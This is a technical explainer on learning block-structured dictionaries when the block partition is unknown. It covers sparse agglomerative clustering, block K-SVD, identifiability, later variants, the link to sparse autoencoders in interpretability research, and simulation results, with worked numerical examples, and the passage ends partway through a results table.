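# Learning block-structured dictionaries when the block partition is unknown

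## What is a block-structured dictionary, and what if the blocks are unknown?

In signal processing and machine learning, dictionary learning represents each data point as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a learned collection. The collection is called the dictionary, a matrix whose columns are called atoms. A data point's code lists its weights, one per atom, and is sparse if most of them are zero. A dictionary is usually overcomplete, meaning it has more atoms than the data have dimensions. The same data point then has infinitely many codes, and requiring sparsity narrows the choice. The idea took hold in 1996, when Olshausen and Field ran a sparse coding algorithm on natural images. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) recount in *Structuring Sparsity* that the algorithm recovered patterns resembling the receptive fields of cells in the primary visual cortex.

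In some data, the nonzero coefficients come in groups. For example, photographs of one face in a fixed pose but under changing light lie close to a nine-dimensional subspace (Elhamifar and Vidal, 2011, *Block-Sparse Recovery via Convex Optimization*). Describing such a face takes nine atoms rather than one, and a photograph of it uses them together. A block is a group of atoms that jointly span one subspace and switch on or off together. The partition assigns every atom to exactly one block.

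In face recognition, the partition is known in advance because each training photograph is labeled with a person's name. Without those labels, an algorithm has to work out from the data which atoms belong to the same block while it is still learning the atoms.

### Six atoms in three blocks

A small example fixes the terms. The data have four dimensions, and the dictionary has six atoms in three blocks of two:

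- Block 1: (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0)
- Block 2: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1)
- Block 3: (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8)

Each block spans a plane. The data point (3, 6, 4, 8) is 5 times the fifth atom plus 10 times the sixth, so one exact code for it is (0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 10). Another is (3, 6, 4, 8, 0, 0), which uses the first four atoms. The block sparsity of a code is the number of blocks in which it has a nonzero coefficient. It is one for the first code and two for the second, so a method that minimizes block sparsity would choose the first.

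The number of active blocks in a code can differ from the number of nonzero coefficients. The codes (2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) both have two nonzero coefficients, but the first uses one block and the second uses two. Elhamifar and Vidal give a more extreme case, a code over 100 blocks in which only two are active but 200 of the 298 coefficients are nonzero. The reason for counting blocks is that a code specifies both which subspaces contribute to the data point and where in each of them the contribution lies. Fel and colleagues argue that only the choice of subspaces should be sparse, with no position inside an active block preferred over any other.

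### The joint problem

Rosenblum, Zelnik-Manor and Eldar (2010), in *Dictionary Optimization for Block-Sparse Representations*, put the search for atoms and the search for blocks into a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{D,\,d,\,\Theta}\ \|X-D\Theta\|_F \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\Theta_i\|_{0,d}\le k \ \text{ for every data point } i, \qquad |d_j|\le s \ \text{ for every block } j$$

| Symbol | Meaning | In the six-atom example |
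|---|---|---|
| $X$ | the data, one data point per column | four rows |
| $D$ | the dictionary, one atom of length 1 per column | four rows, six columns |
| $\Theta$ | the codes; column $\Theta_i$ belongs to data point $i$ | six rows |
| $d$ | the partition, written as one block label per atom | [1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3] |
| $d_j$ | the set of atoms in block $j$ | $d_3$ = {5, 6} |
| $\Vert\Theta_i\Vert_{0,d}$ | the block sparsity of code $i$ | 1 for (0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 10) |
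| $k$ | the most blocks that a data point may use | 1 |
| $s$ | the most atoms that a block may hold | 2 |

The reconstruction error $\|X-D\Theta\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the data and their reconstructions. The user chooses $k$, $s$ and the number of atoms, and everything else has to be learned from the data.

The partition $d$ does not appear in the error and only affects which codes the constraints allow. This is why the problem needs the cap $s$ on block size. In the journal version, *Dictionary Optimization for Block-Sparse Representations*, Zelnik-Manor, Rosenblum and Eldar (2012) note that without a cap their method would end with one block containing every atom. Every code would then have a block sparsity of at most one, so the limit $k$ would not exclude any code. Raising $s$ only adds allowed solutions, so the lowest possible error can fall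 but never rise, and the error alone is not enough to choose the block size.

Setting $s = 1$ gives ordinary dictionary learning. Every atom is then its own block, the partition is simply [1, 2, 3, …], and the block sparsity of a code is its number of nonzero coefficients. The problem becomes

$$\min_{D,\,\Theta}\ \|X-D\Theta\|_F \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\Theta_i\|_0\le k \ \text{ for every data point } i$$

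where $\|\Theta_i\|_0$ counts nonzero coefficients. This is the problem that K-SVD, a standard dictionary learning algorithm, tackles by refitting one atom at a time.

The case $k = 1$ is also familiar. Each data point lies in a single subspace, so sorting the points by subspace, a task known as subspace clustering, is enough to reveal the blocks. When $k$ is two or more, sorting no longer works because a typical data point is a sum of contributions from several subspaces and lies in none of them. Zelnik-Manor and colleagues point out that subspace clustering methods do not treat this more general case.

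### Why exhaustive search fails

One could in principle try every partition and keep the best. For six atoms in three pairs there are only 15. But Rosenblum and colleagues test their method on synthetic dictionaries of 60 atoms in 20 blocks of three, which is still tiny by current standards, and there the count is

$$\frac{60!}{20!\cdot 6^{20}} \approx 9.4\times 10^{47}$$

This count starts from the 60! ways to order the 60 atoms, with each ordering cut into 20 consecutive triples. The order of the triples doesn't matter, so we divide by 20!, which gives (3n)!/n! for n = 20 (sequence *A064350* in the OEIS). The order of the three atoms within each triple doesn't matter either, so we also divide by 6²⁰. A computer that checked a trillion partitions per second would need about 3 × 10²⁸ years to check them all. The constraint also allows blocks smaller than three, which adds more partitions.

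Even when the dictionary and its blocks are known, each data point still needs a code. Elhamifar and Vidal point out that finding the code with the fewest active blocks is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every such problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Practical methods therefore approximate the solution. Rosenblum and colleagues alternate between sparse agglomerative clustering (SAC), which greedily merges atoms that the same data points use, and block K-SVD (BK-SVD), which refits the atoms of one block at a time.

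### What no method can recover

Some features of the original dictionary, such as the numbering of the blocks, cannot be recovered from the data. Swapping the labels of blocks 1 and 2, along with the matching columns of $D$ and rows of $\Theta$, does not change the reconstruction.

The choice of atoms inside a block is the more important one. Let $D_j$ be the columns of $D$ that belong to block $j$, let $\Theta^j$ be the matching rows of $\Theta$, and let $W$ be any invertible matrix of the right size. Then

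$$D_j\,\Theta^j = (D_j W)(W^{-1}\Theta^j)$$

so the new atoms $D_jW$ fit the data exactly as well as the old ones, with the same blocks active on the same data points. In the six-atom example, one could replace the atoms of block 1 by (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2. The point (2, 1, 0, 0), which had coefficients 2 and 1, now has coefficients 3/√2 and 1/√2. The plane is the same plane.

Ordinary dictionary learning has a much milder version of this problem, because a dictionary can be unique only up to the order and scale of its atoms (*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, 2011). With blocks, the scale factor for each atom is replaced by a full matrix for each block, which mixes the atoms in that block. Kong and Lucey's uniqueness theorem in *On the Uniqueness of Group Sparse Coding* (2015) holds up to this mixing and a reordering of the blocks.

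Requiring the atoms of a block to be orthonormal, that is, perpendicular and of length 1, does not fully remove the freedom in choosing a basis, because any rotation of an orthonormal basis is also orthonormal and gives the same error. Rosenblum and colleagues write that the solution is unique up to the order of the atoms under this requirement. Their update does compute one particular orthonormal basis, but the claim is too strong as a statement about the objective. Fel and colleagues conclude from this freedom that the unit of the model is the subspace, not any particular basis of it.

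Learning therefore means finding a set of subspaces. Two runs can reach the same solution even if their dictionaries share no atoms. Unless a further assumption fixes the basis, a label for one atom in a block describes an arbitrarily chosen axis.

### Sparse autoencoders and the weekday circle

Much of the current interest in unknown blocks comes from research on how neural networks work internally. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to reconstruct the activations of a larger one, such as a language model, from a wide code whose entries are mostly zero. Its decoder is a dictionary in which each direction is an atom, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) treats SAEs as estimators for the classical dictionary learning problem. A standard SAE corresponds to $s = 1$, with one direction per feature. *Not All Language Model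 Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found features that need more than one direction. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the representations of the seven weekdays lie in calendar order around a circle, which spans two dimensions. If day number $a$ sits at the point (cos 2π$a$/7, sin 2π$a$/7), days 1 and 6 have the same first coordinate, so the second is needed to distinguish them. The weekday circle is the standard example of a multidimensional feature, a property that a network represents in a subspace of two or more dimensions. An SAE has to spread such a feature over several atoms, in patterns that *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes, and its architecture does not mark these atoms as a group.

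### Optimum, uniqueness and truth

When an algorithm returns a set of blocks, three things can be wrong with it, and they call for different remedies.

The algorithm may have stopped at a poor solution. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) construct a case with two true features and two learned ones, where one learned feature responds to both true features and the other responds to nothing. Adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder does not reduce the error, so training can stall at an error of 1 although an error of 0 is possible. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) found a similar problem with blocks in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*. They trained a block-based relative of the SAE on synthetic data, with blocks of one, two and three dimensions available. The best assignment of features to blocks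 would have given a lower error than blocks of equal size, but training did not reach it under any of the four selection rules they tried. Once a feature had settled in a block during the first passes over the data, moving it to another block would have raised the error for a long time.

A better optimiser does not help if the optimum is not unique. Suppose $k$ is 2 instead of 1 in the six-atom example. There are 15 ways to pair up the atoms, and in each of them some two pairs together span all four dimensions. Every partition therefore reconstructs every possible data point with zero error, so minimising the error does not identify the blocks. Tang and colleagues prove a related result for SAEs and similar models: with more learned features than true ones, the equations for zero loss (in their approximation for very sparse data) have many solutions, and some of these recover none of the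 true features. Uniqueness has to come from assumptions, for instance that the blocks are statistically independent of one another, or that the codes are block-sparse enough and varied enough.

Even a unique optimum may not match whatever produced the data, because the model may be wrong. This can be checked on synthetic data, but nobody knows the true subspaces for real activations, and Fel and colleagues present the idea that activations are sums of a few low-dimensional pieces as a hypothesis. Nelson and colleagues instead measure whether independent training runs give nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to the order and sign of the atoms. They regard this as a precondition for finding the true concepts. If two runs differ by more than order and sign, at least one of them is wrong, although two runs that agree may both be wrong in the same way.

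The weekday circle is a test case for how much can be inferred from a subspace once it is found. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift the representation towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B but found that phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", cause shifts of similar size. Moving the representation halfway along the circle towards a neighbouring day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the weekday plane changed it by one to two hours. They conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states that happen to sit on a circle. The seven representations do lie in the plane, but most of the plane may not represent anything.

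A model may also contain geometry that it doesn't use to calculate. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the same Llama model questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model's representations of the months are circular, but it computes 6 + 8 = 14 with a general mechanism for base-10 addition and then converts 14 into February, rather than adding by moving around the circle.

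## How are blocks and atoms learned together?

The alternating method of Rosenblum and colleagues extends K-SVD, which repeatedly codes the data with the current atoms and then refits the atoms to the data. Their method adds a grouping step between these two. Below, the data consist of $L$ points in $N$ dimensions, and there are $K$ atoms.

### K-SVD: refitting one atom at a time

The coding step holds the dictionary fixed and gives each data point a code with at most $k$ nonzero coefficients. The usual tool is orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), a greedy algorithm that treats each data point $x$ separately:

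1. Set the residual $r$ equal to $x$.
2. Select the atom whose inner product with $r$ is largest in absolute value.
3. Refit the coefficients of all selected atoms by least squares, and set $r$ to the part of $x$ that they leave unexplained.
4. Go back to step 2 until there are $k$ selected atoms or $r$ is zero.

The point (3, 6, 4, 8) from the six-atom example has inner products 3, 6, 4, 8, 5 and 10 with the six atoms, so OMP selects the sixth atom with coefficient 10. This leaves the residual $r$ = (3, 0, 4, 0), whose inner products are 3, 0, 4, 0, 5 and 0. OMP then selects the fifth atom with coefficient 5, which reduces the residual to zero. The resulting code (0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 10) lies entirely in block 3, even though OMP is given no information about blocks.

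The second step goes through the atoms one by one. For atom $j$, let $\omega_j$ be the set of data points that have a nonzero coefficient for it. K-SVD removes the contributions of all other atoms from these data points:

$$R_{\omega_j}=X_{\omega_j}-\sum_{i\ne j}D_i\,\Theta^i_{\omega_j}$$

The subscript $\omega_j$ means that only the columns for those data points enter. The matrix $R_{\omega_j}$ is what atom $j$ has to explain. One atom multiplied by a row of coefficients is a matrix of rank one, so the best refit is the best rank-one approximation of $R_{\omega_j}$. The singular value decomposition (SVD) supplies it. It writes $R_{\omega_j}=U\Delta V^\top$, where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are orthonormal and $\Delta$ is diagonal with its largest entries first. The update is

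$$D_j=U_1,\qquad \Theta^j_{\omega_j}=\Delta_{11}V_1^\top$$

The new atom automatically has length 1. Coefficients outside $\omega_j$ stay at zero, so the codes remain as sparse as before. K-SVD then updates the next atom using the new values, and after $K$ such decompositions it codes the data again.

An older algorithm, the method of optimal directions, refits all atoms in a single least-squares calculation while keeping the coefficients fixed. Rosenblum and colleagues write that K-SVD converges faster but that the two reach similar errors.

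### Sparse agglomerative clustering: finding the partition

SAC holds the dictionary fixed and looks for a partition. Since the atoms of a block are active together, two rows of $\Theta$ with similar patterns of zeros probably belong to the same block.

SAC needs codes before it has any blocks. It starts with every atom as its own block, $d$ = [1, 2, …, $K$], and codes the data with OMP. The limit is now $k\times s$ atoms per data point, since a sum of contributions from $k$ blocks of $s$ atoms can involve that many. With these codes fixed, SAC looks for the partition under which they use the fewest blocks in total:

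$$\min_{d}\ \sum_{i=1}^{L}\|\Theta_i\|_{0,d}\quad\text{subject to}\quad |d_j|\le s\ \text{ for every block } j$$

Let $\omega_j$ now be the set of data points with a nonzero coefficient for at least one atom of block $j$. A data point with three active blocks adds 3 to the sum above, and it also appears in three of the sets $\omega_j$. Counting by data point or by block therefore gives the same total:

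$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}\|\Theta_i\|_{0,d}=\sum_{j}|\omega_j|$$

Merging blocks $a$ and $b$ replaces $\omega_a$ and $\omega_b$ by their union and leaves the other sets as they were. The total falls by

$$|\omega_a|+|\omega_b|-|\omega_a\cup\omega_b|=|\omega_a\cap\omega_b|$$

Merging two blocks lowers the objective by the number of data points that use both, because each of those points counted twice before the merge and counts once after it. The merge that lowers the objective most is therefore the one between the two blocks that share the most data points.

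SAC therefore searches all pairs with $|d_a|+|d_b|\le s$, merges the pair with the largest overlap, gives the merged block the union of the two sets, and repeats until no pair meets the size limit. An implementation must remove block $b$ from the list after the merge, because an empty block would always be small enough to merge again and the loop would never end.

Rosenblum and colleagues illustrate the procedure with four atoms, four data points and $s=2$. A cross marks a nonzero coefficient:

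| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | $\omega$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atom 1 | × | | | × | {1, 4} |
| Atom 2 | | | × | | {3} |
| Atom 3 | × | | | × | {1, 4} |
| Atom 4 | | × | × | | {2, 3} |

The objective starts at 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 7. Atoms 1 and 3 share two data points, atoms 2 and 4 share one (point 3), and no other pair shares any. SAC merges atoms 1 and 3 first, which lowers the objective to 5. That block is now full, so SAC can only merge atoms 2 and 4. This lowers the objective to 4 and gives the partition [1, 2, 1, 2]. No partition could lower the objective further, because each of the four data points needs at least one block.

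Rosenblum and colleagues considered K-means and similar methods but chose to cluster by merging, because those methods need a starting guess for the clusters and work poorly on very sparse patterns. They also preferred to limit the size of blocks rather than their number, because limiting the number could produce one very large block and many single atoms.

In the journal version, Rosenblum and colleagues point out that the size limit prevents two blocks of size $s-1$ from merging. With $s=3$, SAC might pair up all the atoms and then stop, leaving no block of three. Elsewhere in the same article they describe the final blocks as having size $s$, but SAC is only meant to produce blocks of that size and does not guarantee it.

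### Block K-SVD: refitting one block at a time

Once there is a partition, each data point needs a new code that uses at most $k$ blocks. Block orthogonal matching pursuit (BOMP) works like OMP, but at each step it selects the whole block whose subspace captures the most of the residual. If the atoms in a block are perpendicular, the amount captured is $\|D_j^\top r\|_2$. For the point (3, 6, 4, 8), the three blocks of the six-atom example capture lengths of about 6.7, 8.9 and 11.2. The last figure equals the length of the point, so BOMP selects block 3 and finishes in one step. Newly merged atoms are usually not perpendicular, so an implementation should first compute an orthonormal basis for each new block.

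BK-SVD then goes through the blocks in turn. For block $j$ it removes the contributions of all other blocks from the data points that use it:

$$R_{\omega_j}=X_{\omega_j}-\sum_{i\ne j}D_i\,\Theta^i_{\omega_j}$$

This is the K-SVD formula again, except that $D_i$ now stands for all the atoms in block $i$ and $\Theta^i$ for their rows of coefficients. A block of $p=|d_j|$ atoms can contribute a matrix of rank up to $p$, so BK-SVD keeps the first $p$ components of $R_{\omega_j}=U\Delta V^\top$ instead of only the first:

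$$D_j=[U_1,\dots,U_p],\qquad \Theta^j_{\omega_j}=[\Delta_{11}V_1,\dots,\Delta_{pp}V_p]^\top$$

No other choice of $p$ atoms and coefficients fits $R_{\omega_j}$ better. The remaining squared error on these data points is the sum of the squared singular values from $\Delta_{p+1,p+1}$ onwards. If fewer than $p$ data points use the block, the surplus atoms can be removed without increasing the error.

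Updating the whole dictionary once takes about $K/s$ decompositions, compared with $K$ for K-SVD. The block update can also make progress where the atom-by-atom update gets stuck. For example, suppose a block has two atoms, and the two data points that use it are (3, 1) and (3, −1) after the other blocks' contributions are subtracted. Suppose also that atom 2 is currently (1, 0), with coefficient −3 on both points.

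K-SVD refits atom 1 first. It removes the contribution of atom 2, which leaves (6, 1) and (6, −1). The best direction for these points is (1, 0), with coefficient 6 on both. It then removes the contribution of atom 1 to refit atom 2, which leaves (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The best direction is again (1, 0), with coefficient −3 on both, so this step changes nothing. Both atoms point the same way, so the block reconstructs both data points as (3, 0), and further passes give the same result. BK-SVD fits both atoms at once, finds (1, 0) and (0, 1), and reconstructs the data exactly.

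Rosenblum and colleagues describe the general case, in which $R=U\Delta V^\top$ is the residual without the block and atom 2 equals $U_1$ with coefficients $-\Delta_{11}V_1^\top$. K-SVD then sets atom 1 to $U_1$ as well and leaves atom 2 unchanged, so the block removes only the first component of $R$, whereas BK-SVD removes the first two. They print $\Delta_{11}V_1^\top$ for the new coefficients of atom 1, but with this definition of $R$ the correct value is $2\Delta_{11}V_1^\top$, which is 6 rather than 3 in the numerical example.

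### The full loop

Once the user has chosen $k$, $s$ and $K$, the complete method runs as follows:

1. Learn a starting dictionary with K-SVD.
2. Reset the partition to single atoms and code every data point by OMP with $k\times s$ atoms.
3. Merge blocks by largest overlap until the size limit allows no further merge.
4. Code every data point again by BOMP with $k$ blocks.
5. Refit each block in turn by the truncated SVD.
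6. Return to step 2 until the result stops changing.

Selecting $K$ data points at random in step 1 gives similar results but slightly slower convergence. Rosenblum and colleagues ran the full method for up to 250 iterations in their tests.

Rosenblum and colleagues run BK-SVD (steps 4 and 5) only once per regrouping, rather than repeating it until convergence, because this makes SAC better at avoiding traps. A likely reason is that the first partitions contain mistakes, and many rounds of refitting would adapt the atoms to the wrong blocks, so the next codes would tend to reinforce the mistakes. Step 2 discards the old partition every time, so two atoms that SAC grouped by mistake can be separated in the next round.

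Merging continues in step 3 even when the remaining blocks have no data points in common. Such a merge leaves SAC's objective unchanged but can lower the error at the next refit, because each data point may use $k$ blocks whatever their size, and a larger block gives it more atoms. This is reasonable for reconstruction but makes the blocks harder to interpret, since SAC fills them up to the limit whether or not the data have block structure. Two atoms in the same block may never have been active together, which the partition alone does not show but a record of the overlap at each merge would.

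The method needs a moderate amount of computation for small dictionaries. Rosenblum and colleagues put the clustering at $L\cdot K^2$ operations, the OMP coding before it at $L((ks)^2K+2NK)$ and the block coding at $L(k^2K+2NK)$. For $L=5{,}000$ data points of $N=30$ dimensions, $K=60$ atoms, $k=2$ and $s=3$, these steps take about 18, 29 and 19 million operations respectively. Li (2019), in *Blind Source Separation Based on Sparsity*, gives $K^3$ for the clustering and considers it too slow even for medium-sized data sets. The clustering takes $K^3$ operations if the program compares all pairs again after every merge. Counting the overlaps beforehand takes more operations than that when there are more data points than atoms.

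### Why there is no guarantee of a global optimum

Only step 5 is exact, and only for one block at a time with the other blocks and the choice of active blocks held fixed. The other steps are approximations, and each can fail in a different way.

OMP and BOMP never undo a selection. If the first atom is a poor choice, later selections have to correct for it, and the atoms that appear together in the code may come from different blocks. SAC then counts overlaps that do not reflect the true partition.

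Greedy merging can miss the best partition even when the codes are right. Suppose $s=2$ and there are seven data points: three use atoms 2 and 3, two use atoms 1 and 2, and two use atoms 3 and 4. The objective starts at 14. SAC first merges atoms 2 and 3, which have the largest overlap, and the objective falls to 11. Only atoms 1 and 4 are then left to pair, and merging them doesn't lower the objective further. Pairing 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 would have lowered it to 10.

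This weakness is avoidable for blocks of two. The best partition for given codes is then a maximum-weight matching, which standard graph algorithms find exactly in polynomial time. For blocks of three, the problem includes dividing a graph into triangles, which is NP-complete, so some approximation is hard to avoid.

Also, SAC minimises the total number of active blocks rather than the reconstruction error, while the constraint applies to each data point separately. Suppose that $k=1$ in the example above and that the four atoms are perpendicular. SAC's partition splits four of the seven data points across two blocks, while the other partition splits only three. BOMP can keep only one block for each data point, so the split points are only partly reconstructed.

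The error can therefore rise from one round to the next. Rosenblum and colleagues note that alternating between codes and atoms never raises the error, and so reaches a local minimum. This holds if every step finds its optimum, which greedy coding does not ensure even in plain K-SVD. An implementation should therefore return the best dictionary and partition it has found rather than the last ones. Even if the error never rose, the result would depend on the starting dictionary. For future work, Rosenblum and colleagues suggest making the method less likely to get stuck in local minima and replacing rarely used blocks with the data points that the dictionary represents worst.

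### Variants that measure overlap differently

The overlap in SAC is one of several possible measures of how similarly two blocks are used. Eksioglu, in *A Clustering Based Framework for Dictionary Block Structure Identification*, treats the dictionary as given and describes each atom by a row of ones and zeros that records which data points use it. Any clustering method for binary rows can then form the blocks, and SAC's merging step is a special case. Eksioglu compares two measures for a pair of atoms:

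- Inner-product similarity counts the data points that use both atoms.
- Hamming similarity counts the data points on which the two atoms agree, including those that use neither.

For blocks with several atoms, a linkage rule combines the pairwise values by taking their maximum, minimum or average. SAC instead combines the rows of a block into one row, with a one wherever any of its atoms is active, and takes the inner product of the combined rows. Suppose one block holds two atoms, used by the data points {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and a third atom is used by {3, 4}. The overlap between the block and the third atom is 2 under SAC's measure, while the average over pairs is 1. A block already used by many data points therefore tends to have a higher similarity to other blocks under SAC's measure than under the average. In Eksioglu's simulations, both measures with the average rule found the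 correct blocks at noise levels where SAC still missed some.

Those simulations activate all blocks equally often. When frequencies differ, each measure has a weakness. Among 5,000 data points, two unrelated atoms that are each active on a random half will share about 1,250 of them, while two atoms that are always active together but only on 100 points share just 100. Inner-product similarity, like SAC's overlap, therefore ranks the unrelated pair higher. Hamming similarity ranks the pairs correctly because it also counts points where both atoms are inactive, so the unrelated pair agrees on about 2,500 points and the related pair on all 5,000. But two rare atoms that are active on non-overlapping sets of 100 points also agree on 4,800.

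Eksioglu's procedure also stops earlier than SAC, when no permitted pair has a similarity above zero. With the inner-product measure, atoms that never occur together therefore stay in separate blocks.

### Variants that change the atom update

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *BSIK-SVD*, keep the blocks unknown but limit coherence, which measures how closely atoms point in the same direction. Their two-stage clustering requires a minimum distance between blocks and a maximum block size, and a further term in the objective penalises coherence between blocks. Limiting coherence helps because if two blocks span similar subspaces, a greedy coder can use either for the same data point, which makes the usage sets unreliable.

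*Block and Group Regularized Sparse Modeling for Dictionary Learning* (Chi, Ali and colleagues, 2013) instead penalizes coherence between atoms in the same block and keeps the partition fixed during training. BK-SVD needs no such penalty because the atoms it computes for a block are already orthogonal.

Seghouane, Iqbal and Abed-Meraim, in *Sequential structured dictionary learning for block sparse representations*, replace the separate coding and refitting steps by a single pass over the blocks. They drop the fixed limit of $k$ blocks and charge each active block a penalty in proportion to the length of its coefficient vector. For block $j$ with $p$ atoms, let $E$ be all the data minus the contributions of the other blocks, with columns $e_i$. Two updates alternate until the block settles:

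$$\Theta^j_i=\max\!\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\lambda\sqrt{p}}{2\,\|D_j^\top e_i\|_2}\right)D_j^\top e_i$$

$$D_j=UV^\top,\quad\text{where}\quad E\,(\Theta^j)^\top=U\Lambda V^\top$$

The first line shortens the block's coefficient vector without changing its direction, and sets it to zero if it is too short. With $\lambda\sqrt p=4$, for example, coefficients of (3, 4) have length 5 and are multiplied by 0.6 to give (1.8, 2.4), while any vector of length 2 or less becomes zero. The second line gives the best orthonormal atoms for these coefficients. Unlike BK-SVD, this update can switch a block on or off for a data point while it refits the atoms.

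In a test with heavy noise and two active blocks per data point, one run of Seghouane and colleagues' method took 3.6 seconds, compared with 4.8 for BK-SVD and 9.9 for K-SVD. With five active blocks, the times were 3.5, 10.2 and 13.7 seconds. But the method assumes that the partition is known, so it could replace steps 4 and 5 of the loop but not SAC. The user also has to tune $\lambda$ to get the desired number of active blocks.

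*Blind Compressed Sensing Over a Structured Union of Subspaces* (Silva, Chen and colleagues, 2011) extends block-sparse dictionary learning to incomplete measurements, such as image patches with missing pixels. *Robust Structured Dictionary Learning for Block Sparse Representations Using alpha-Divergence* (Seghouane) replaces the usual data-fitting term with one that is less sensitive to outliers.

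### Grouping by correlation or class label

Kumar and Sinha (2017), in *Correlation and Class Based Block Formation for Improved Structured Dictionary Learning*, question the use of OMP codes for grouping. After OMP selects an atom, the residual is perpendicular to that atom, so it has only a small inner product with similar atoms. Take the atoms (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and the data point (0.95, 0.2, 0.4). The inner products are 0.95, 0.88 and 0.4, so OMP selects the first atom. With the new residual, the second atom's inner product falls to 0.12 while the third's stays at 0.4, so OMP selects the third atom next. Similar atoms therefore rarely appear in the same code, and SAC tends to put them in different blocks.

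Their alternative ignores the codes and groups atoms that point in similar directions. For each atom, it adds up the absolute correlations with that atom's $s-1$ closest neighbours. The atom with the highest sum forms a block with those neighbours, and the procedure repeats with the remaining atoms. Once about 20% of the atoms are left, the method lowers the block size step by step to avoid grouping unrelated atoms.

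On synthetic data this gave a reconstruction error of 0.018, against 0.022 for SAC. When both methods used blocks of five atoms but the true blocks had three, the errors were 0.045 and 0.159. But Kumar and Sinha built each true block from noisy copies of a single atom, with an average correlation of 0.68 inside blocks, so this data favours methods that group correlated atoms. Atoms of one block need not be correlated, because any basis of the block's subspace can be used. BK-SVD makes the atoms in a block perpendicular, so a single pass removes their correlations. In these reconstruction tests, Kumar and Sinha computed the correlation-based partition once and kept it fixed.

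Their main interest was in speaker verification, the task of deciding whether a recording comes from a given person. There, recordings of one speaker should activate the same blocks each time. They also tried SAC with least angle regression (LARS), a coding method that is less prone to separating similar atoms, and a version of the correlation method that only groups atoms from the same speaker. Lower values are better in both columns:

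| Grouping method | Detection cost | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with OMP | 0.467 | 14.40% |
| SAC with LARS | 0.455 | 11.31% |
| Correlation | 0.442 | 12.25% |
| Correlation within speakers | 0.398 | 13.51% |

The detection cost, the main measure, emphasises a low rate of false alarms. SAC with LARS did best on the equal error rate, which is the error at the setting where false alarms and misses are equally frequent. The gain from speaker labels is also hard to isolate, because the dictionary that uses them starts from up to six atoms per speaker, while the others start from 1,200 atoms for women and 800 for men. A fairer comparison is with a BK-SVD dictionary whose blocks come from the speaker labels and stay fixed. Its detection cost was 0.447, and letting the blocks change within each speaker lowered this to 0.398. The labels supply part of the partition in both cases, so the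 blocks are only partly unknown.

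## How often does the alternating method find the true blocks?

In simulations by Rosenblum and colleagues, the alternating method recovered 93% of the true blocks from noiseless data with two active blocks per data point. It did much worse with more active blocks or strong noise. The journal version adds tests on images, where nobody knows the true blocks.

### The simulated data and the score

Rosenblum and colleagues started each simulation with a random dictionary of 60 atoms in 30 dimensions, divided into 20 blocks of three, and generated 5,000 data points from it. Each point was the sum of contributions from two randomly chosen blocks, with independent, uniformly distributed coefficients, plus a varying amount of Gaussian noise. They repeated every simulation 50 times, with a new dictionary each time.

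To score a learned block, they compare its subspace with a true one. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, with $s_1$ and $s_2$ columns. The normalised subspace distance is

$$\mathrm{Dist}(S_1,S_2)=\sqrt{1-\frac{\|S_1^\top S_2\|_F^2}{\max(s_1,s_2)}}$$

The distance between two subspaces is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are perpendicular. In the six-atom example, block 3 is 0.8 from block 1 and 0.6 from block 2. The distance does not depend on which basis represents each subspace.

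Each learned block is paired with the closest true block, with no true block used twice, and counts as recovered if the distance between them is below 0.01. This is a strict test. Two three-dimensional subspaces that differ by the same angle in all three directions pass only if that angle is below 0.6 degrees. A plane inside a true three-dimensional block has a distance of 0.58 and fails. If two learned blocks are correct except that they have swapped one atom, both fail. A recovery rate of 93% means 1.4 of the 20 blocks are missing on average, which could come from an average of less than one such swap per run.

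With noise, the threshold can be out of reach even when the grouping is right. Each block appears in about 500 data points. If the coding step chose the right blocks and removed all other contributions exactly, the squared distance would still be roughly

$$\frac{\text{noise variance per dimension}}{\text{signal variance per dimension}}\times\frac{30-3}{500}$$

This gives a distance of about 0.03 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels (dB), where the signal has ten times the energy of the noise, and about 0.01 at 20 dB. A low recovery rate between 10 and 20 dB may therefore be due to slightly inaccurate atoms rather than wrong blocks.

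### SAC with the true dictionary

In one experiment, Rosenblum and colleagues gave SAC the true dictionary, so it had to recover only the partition. With two active blocks per data point, recovery rose quickly to 100% once the signal-to-noise ratio exceeded −5 dB, where the noise has about three times the energy of the signal. Without noise, SAC recovered the whole partition with up to five active blocks per data point and failed with six.

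The counts that SAC relies on explain why it tolerates so much noise. If every code were correct, two atoms would share the following numbers of data points:

| Active blocks $k$ | Atoms in the same block | Atoms in different blocks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 26 | 19 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 158 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 1,250 | 263 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 1,500 | 395 | 3.8 |

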